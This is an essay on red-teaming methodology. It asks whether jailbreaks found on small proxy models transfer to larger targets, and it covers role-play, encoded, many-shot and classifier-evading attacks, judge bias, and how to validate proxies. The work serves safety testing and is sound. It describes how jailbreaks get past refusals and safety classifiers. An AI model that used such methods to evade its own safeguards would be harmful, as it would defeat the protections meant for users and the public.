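The attack was developed on a stand-in and worked on the live system, but the stand-in was a simulation of the whole system, built for this purpose. A forged administrator's message probably exploits how the agent decides whom to trust more than any quirk of wording, and that weakness should carry over to the live system if both present messages in the same way. Wallace and colleagues don't say how closely the simulation matched the live system, or whether the same model ran both. They also tested only one machine, so the result shows that an attack rehearsed in simulation can work, but not how often.

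## What a small stand-in gets wrong, and how to check it

A stand-in can mislead a tester through false alarms, which are attacks that work on the stand-in but not on the target, and missed attacks, which work only on the target. The tester can easily catch false alarms by sending the target the prompts that worked on the stand-in. To catch missed attacks, the tester also has to send prompts that the stand-in resisted, like the 25 in the invented example of 200 prompts, and attacks that a search on the stand-in would never have produced.

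### Both errors in one experiment

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tried about thirty jailbreaks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. These models are long obsolete, but few later experiments show both errors so clearly:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
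| Request in a common text encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Encoding combined with other tricks | did not work | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who used GPT-3.5 as the proxy would have kept the role-play prompt, which never worked on Claude, and discarded the combined attack, which worked best on GPT-4. Yet the overall rates in the bottom row are identical for all three models, so a tester who compared only those would have called GPT-3.5 a perfect proxy.

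GPT-3.5 resisted the encoded requests because it couldn't read them. In 91% of cases its reply was neither a refusal nor an answer, and it also failed on a harmless request in the same encoding. Running a harmless request like this is the easiest check in this field. If the proxy can't carry out an innocent task in the form the attack uses, its resistance to the attack is no evidence that the larger model would resist it.

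### Attacks that need a capable target

Encoded requests need a target that can decode them, and other attacks need a target that learns quickly from its prompt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled long prompts with made-up dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, this failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256 on some tasks. The effect of n examples followed a power law:

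average of −log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

A lower value means that a harmful reply is more probable. The exponent α measures how quickly the examples take effect, C sets the starting point, and K is the value the curve approaches as the number of examples grows without limit.

The team fitted this curve to models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to have a larger α, so attacks on them needed fewer examples to reach the same chance of success.

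An invented case shows how much the exponent matters. Take C = 8 and K = 0 for both models, and treat the average as if it held for every reply. With α = 0.5, the large model reaches a 50% chance of a harmful reply after about 133 examples. A small model with α = 0.25 has a chance of about 9% at that point, and would need some 17,700 examples to reach 50%. Many small models can't even read a prompt that long. (Llama 2 accepted only 4,096 tokens, which limited how far Anil's team could test it.)

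A tester who looks only for successes on the small model will probably miss such an attack. The log-probability of a harmful reply is a more sensitive measure, because it rises long before the first such reply appears. If it rises steadily with more examples, and faster on each larger proxy, the tester should expect the target to be vulnerable. This check needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

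The curve may have the same shape on small and large models for one attack but not for another. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studied an attack that keeps sending random variations of a prompt, and found that a power law fit the results for several frontier models but not for Llama 3 8B.

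Attacks that exploit reasoning can also work better on larger models. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from several families, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Its attack succeeded more often on the larger ones, by an average of about 8 to 12 percentage points depending on the set of requests. This modest rise contrasts with the decline that Pal found for jailbreak templates, so a trend with size measured on one kind of attack doesn't necessarily hold for another.

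### When inability looks like safety

A small model may fail to give harmful help because it won't, or because it can't. To tell the two apart, it helps to split the success rate into three parts:

P(useful harmful reply) = P(understands) × P(complies, if it understands) × P(answers well, if it complies)

With invented numbers:

| | Understands | Complies | Answers well | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
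| Small proxy | 20% | 90% | 50% | 9% |
| Large target | 95% | 30% | 90% | 26% |

The proxy looks almost three times as safe as the target, although it complies with nine out of ten requests that it understands. The target has much better safety training, but it is also capable enough to be dangerous when that training fails.

Controlling for whether the models understood a request can change a result substantially. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), asking for the reply in a simple cipher made no notable difference to the overall success rate, but it nearly doubled the rate among requests the models had understood.

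The last factor, answering well, is hard to measure on harmful questions because few people can grade the answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbreaking the models. The models answered, but their accuracy fell by up to 92%.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on five Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with no limit on its thinking before it answered, lost 7.7%. Part of the gap comes from decoding, since a review of the transcripts found several ciphers that Opus 4.5 could read and Haiku couldn't.

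The averages depend on the mix of attacks, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers. Plain-language attacks lowered the score of every model above Haiku by less than a tenth. Anthropic doesn't publish these models' sizes, so the result concerns capability rather than parameter count. Still, a tester who measured the drop in Haiku's score and assumed the same drop for Opus would badly underestimate how useful a jailbroken Opus is.

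The confound can also make a small model look more vulnerable than it is. Souly and colleagues found that most earlier automated judges gave high scores to replies from models that were willing to help but unable to. In Nguyen and colleagues' low-resource-language test, Vicuna often just translated the harmful request back into English. A review found this in 31 of its 50 selected replies. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counts each of these translations as a successful attack.

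The tester deals with both problems by writing a harmless version of each harmful request, similar in difficulty, and putting it through the same attack. The two models are then compared only on requests whose harmless versions both can answer. A careful comparison also needs the exclusion rule of Howe and colleagues, which removes requests that a model would have answered without any attack.

### Training, tokens and chat formats

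A difference in safety training can produce a false alarm even when both models are equally capable. Wei's team thought Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play. The model refused even a harmless request inside the role-play prompts. No proxy without that training could have predicted the 0% in the table. A tester should therefore try proxies with different kinds of safety training and distrust any attack that works on only one kind.

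An attack can also fail because its text is split into different tokens. A program such as GCG optimises a list of tokens, but a commercial service accepts text, which the target may split differently. Sometimes even the proxy doesn't split the text back into the original tokens. Before concluding that an attack doesn't transfer, the tester should convert it to text and confirm that the text still works on the proxy.

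Anil's team tried three changes to the labels that mark who is speaking in the made-up dialogues. Each change moved the whole curve up or down but left its slope about the same. A proxy with a different chat format might therefore help forecast how fast an attack improves with more examples, but give the wrong success rate for any particular number of examples.

The format also determines which attacks are possible. Someone who has downloaded a model controls every token it reads, including the markers between turns. The standard many-shot attack needs a made-up conversation history. Anil and colleagues note that the ChatGPT and Claude.ai apps didn't let users insert one, though the developer interfaces did. Tests on the proxy should give the attacker only the access that the target's users will have.

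### Safeguards and later patches

A downloaded proxy lacks the screening classifiers that commercial services use, and for its newest models OpenAI adds offline detection of abuse.

To test how much the classifiers matter, Zhu's team sent 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak to three Claude models and checked whether Anthropic's classifier blocked the exchange. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past it, but an attack that a program had optimised against the classifier itself got past 92% to 100% of the time and lowered the models' scores by less than 5%. A search on a bare proxy would not be steered toward that attack, because there is no classifier to evade.

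Sometimes the safeguard changes which model replies. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, Anthropic has the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. An attack that fails on Fable 5 may therefore have failed on Opus 4.8, in which case the result is little evidence about Fable 5's weights. Where possible, the tester should run each attack with the safeguards on and off, and record which layer stopped it.

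Developers also repair weaknesses once they hear about them, which already made it hard to interpret the failure of the Vicuna suffixes on GPT-4 in 2024. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again.

Attack success rates can go out of date quickly. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) reports that the attack method TAP succeeded 34% of the time on the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which had stronger safety training. Earlier work had reported 94% on an early release. But the 2024 paper also used a stricter judge and had people remove false positives, so it's impossible to say how much of the 60-point drop came from the change in the model.

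One product name can also cover two models at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that ChatGPT received new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, while Codex, the company's coding tool, kept the July version. A tester should record the exact version and date, and test the proxy and target within a few days of each other. If published attacks fail, the tester can check for a patch by generating new attacks with the same method and keeping them private. If the new attacks work, the developer has probably blocked the published prompts.

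### The best of many attacks

When a tester picks the attack that scores highest on the proxy, that score overstates how well the attack works, even if nothing is wrong with the proxy. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on 50 requests each, and every attack has a true success rate of 20%. By luck, the best of the 100 will score about 35% on average. On new requests, the same attack will average 20%. If the tester runs those new requests on a new model, the drop looks like poor transfer, though it would have happened on the proxy too.

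The remedy is to choose the attack on one set of requests, measure it again on the proxy with another set, and compare the result on the target with this second measurement. Only the remaining gap can come from the change of model.

Taking the best of many replies also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, and the tester collects 100 replies per request, about 63% of requests will have at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested 50 undisguised harmful requests on Llama 2. None succeeded when sent once. After 100 replies to each, the refusal-phrase judge recorded a success for every request, and a stricter language-model judge did so for half of them. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent or irrelevant. Others may have been real failures of the model, in which case a single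 refusal is weak evidence of safety.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates have to estimate the same sort of quantity, and each has to measure its quantity accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares survival after two years in one group with survival after three years in the other. Comparisons of attack success often make the same mistake by using rates based on different numbers of tries.

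By the formula for repeated attempts, a 5% chance of success per independent try becomes 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%, over 25 tries. But a tester who gave the proxy 25 tries and the target only one can't safely use the formula to correct for this afterwards, because the result depends on how the 5% is spread over the requests:

| Chance of success on each try | Average for one try | At least one success in 25 |
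|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 72% |
| 10% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 5% | 46% |
| 100% on one request in 20, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova's team found this effect in practice when they varied the settings that control randomness in Llama 2's replies. The success rate for one try stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random. This happened because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none. The proxy and target therefore need the same sampling settings as well as the same number of tries.

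The baseline without an attack should also get as many tries as the attack. One large comparison of jailbreaks gave each attack about 50 tries but sent the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova's team sent the plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with very random settings, 83% succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge. If an attack gets many tries and the baseline gets one, almost all of the measured gain in ASR can come from the extra tries.

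Even which of two attacks does better may depend on these choices. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points. When they limited the rewording attack to a single search of up to five replies and allowed the template five replies instead of one, the template beat the rewording attack by 50 points.

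Judges bring in another bias, because they make more mistakes on some models than on others. If h is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured ASR = h × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two imaginary models with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for example, if h is 0.76 and f is 0.16 on one model, and they are 0.90 and 0.30 on the other. A tester who has estimated h and f by checking a sample of replies by hand can reverse the calculation:

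true ASR = (measured ASR − f) ÷ (h − f)

For the second model, that gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 50%. The tester has to estimate h and f separately for the proxy and the target, because a judge that works well on a frontier model's fluent replies may be useless on a small model's rambling ones. In a blind human check of 500 replies, *Escaping Alignment* found that only 14% of the jailbreaks that one judge reported on Qwen2.5-3B were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge.

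The requests also have to match, and they have to be harmful. The collection with the innocent question about dating apps also had ten supposedly forbidden political requests. Chouldechova's team found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

### Which version did the developer test?

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain some of the information needed to judge such comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the jailbreak tests were run on the model without its production safeguards. The tests included a fixed set of prompts that attacker models such as GPT-Red had found by searching for jailbreaks against earlier GPT models, so the older models served as proxies for Astra.

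Astra refused far more of these prompts than its predecessors did. OpenAI points out that the older models' low scores are expected, since the attackers designed the prompts to break those models. Two equally robust models would show the same pattern. Suppose each fails on 10% of prompts, independently of the other. If a tester keeps only the prompts that break the old model, the new one will resist 90% of them and the old one will resist none. The fixed set also can't reveal attacks that work only on Astra.

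OpenAI partly made up for this by drawing half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used for training. It also ran a second test in which attackers talked to Astra itself over several turns and adapted to its answers. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too, which is stronger evidence of progress because the test didn't replay old prompts.

Even within the card, results on prompt injection are hard to compare. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, counted per query. Gray Swan, an outside company, estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% held independently on every attempt, the chance over 15 attempts would be only about 3%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different attacks and scenarios. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks date from April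 2026 or earlier, months before Astra's release in September, so attackers probably wrote them for other models.

Gray Swan tested a checkpoint with safeguards on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint, another without the usual biology refusals, and two configurations with safeguards. These choices suit different questions, but a reader told only that "outside experts tested Astra" would not know which system the results describe.

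Other developers disclose less, or test something slightly different from what they release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports only evaluations of a near-final checkpoint. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the final version unless it states otherwise, but the outside evaluators had access to an early snapshot. Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with misuse, on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for the model's own tendencies, but it would not hold for attack success on the deployed products because their safeguards differ.

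The stand-ins in these documents are earlier snapshots, older models and differently protected copies, not smaller models. An early snapshot is probably a closer match than any small relative, but it may still be a poor one. Schaeffer's image attacks lost much of their effect when a model had extra training.

### A validation procedure

A tester who wants to rely on a small model should first decide what it is supposed to predict, because each claim has its own test:

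| Claim about the proxy | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It finds prompts that work on the target | Success on the target of prompts that worked on the proxy and of prompts that failed there | Both groups succeed about equally often |
| It puts models or attacks in the right order | Rank correlation over several models or attacks | The order changes on new ones |
| It predicts the target's success rate | Error of a forecast made in advance | The true rate falls outside the forecast range |

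The test itself could go as follows:

1. Fix the requests, the judge, the number of tries, the sampling settings and the attacker's access, and keep them the same for every model.
2. Send the plain requests with the same number of tries as the attack, and send harmless requests through the attack to check that each model can handle its form.
3. Test several sizes from the target's family, with similar safety training if possible. To claim a correct ranking, use at least four or five targets. With three, a proxy has a one-in-six chance of getting the order right by luck, and with five the chance is one in 120.
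4. Hold out the largest model available. Write down a forecast for it, with a range, before sending it a single prompt.
5. Send the held-out model all the prompts that worked on the proxy and a random sample of those that failed.
6. Add attacks that didn't come from the proxy, such as human-written ones, encoded requests, long prompts with many examples, and a short search on the large model itself.
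7. Check a sample of replies from each model by hand, correct the rates, and report the missed attacks along with the uncertainty.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 prompts, of which 200 work on the proxy. The tester sends all 200 to the large model, and 60 succeed. The tester also sends it 100 prompts drawn at random from the 800 that failed on the proxy, and 5 succeed, which suggests about 40 missed attacks among the 800. Screening on the proxy therefore caught 60 of the roughly 100 prompts that work on the large model.

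That 60% is a rough estimate. With 5 successes in 100, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, or from 13 to 90 missed attacks, so the proxy may have found from 40% to 82% of the working prompts. Even if none of the 100 had worked, the 95% upper limit would be about 3%, or 24 missed attacks. The estimate also covers only the 1,000 prompts that the search produced. If the proxy can't decode ciphers, the search will probably have dropped them early, and only the separate attacks in step 6 can show whether the large model is vulnerable to them.
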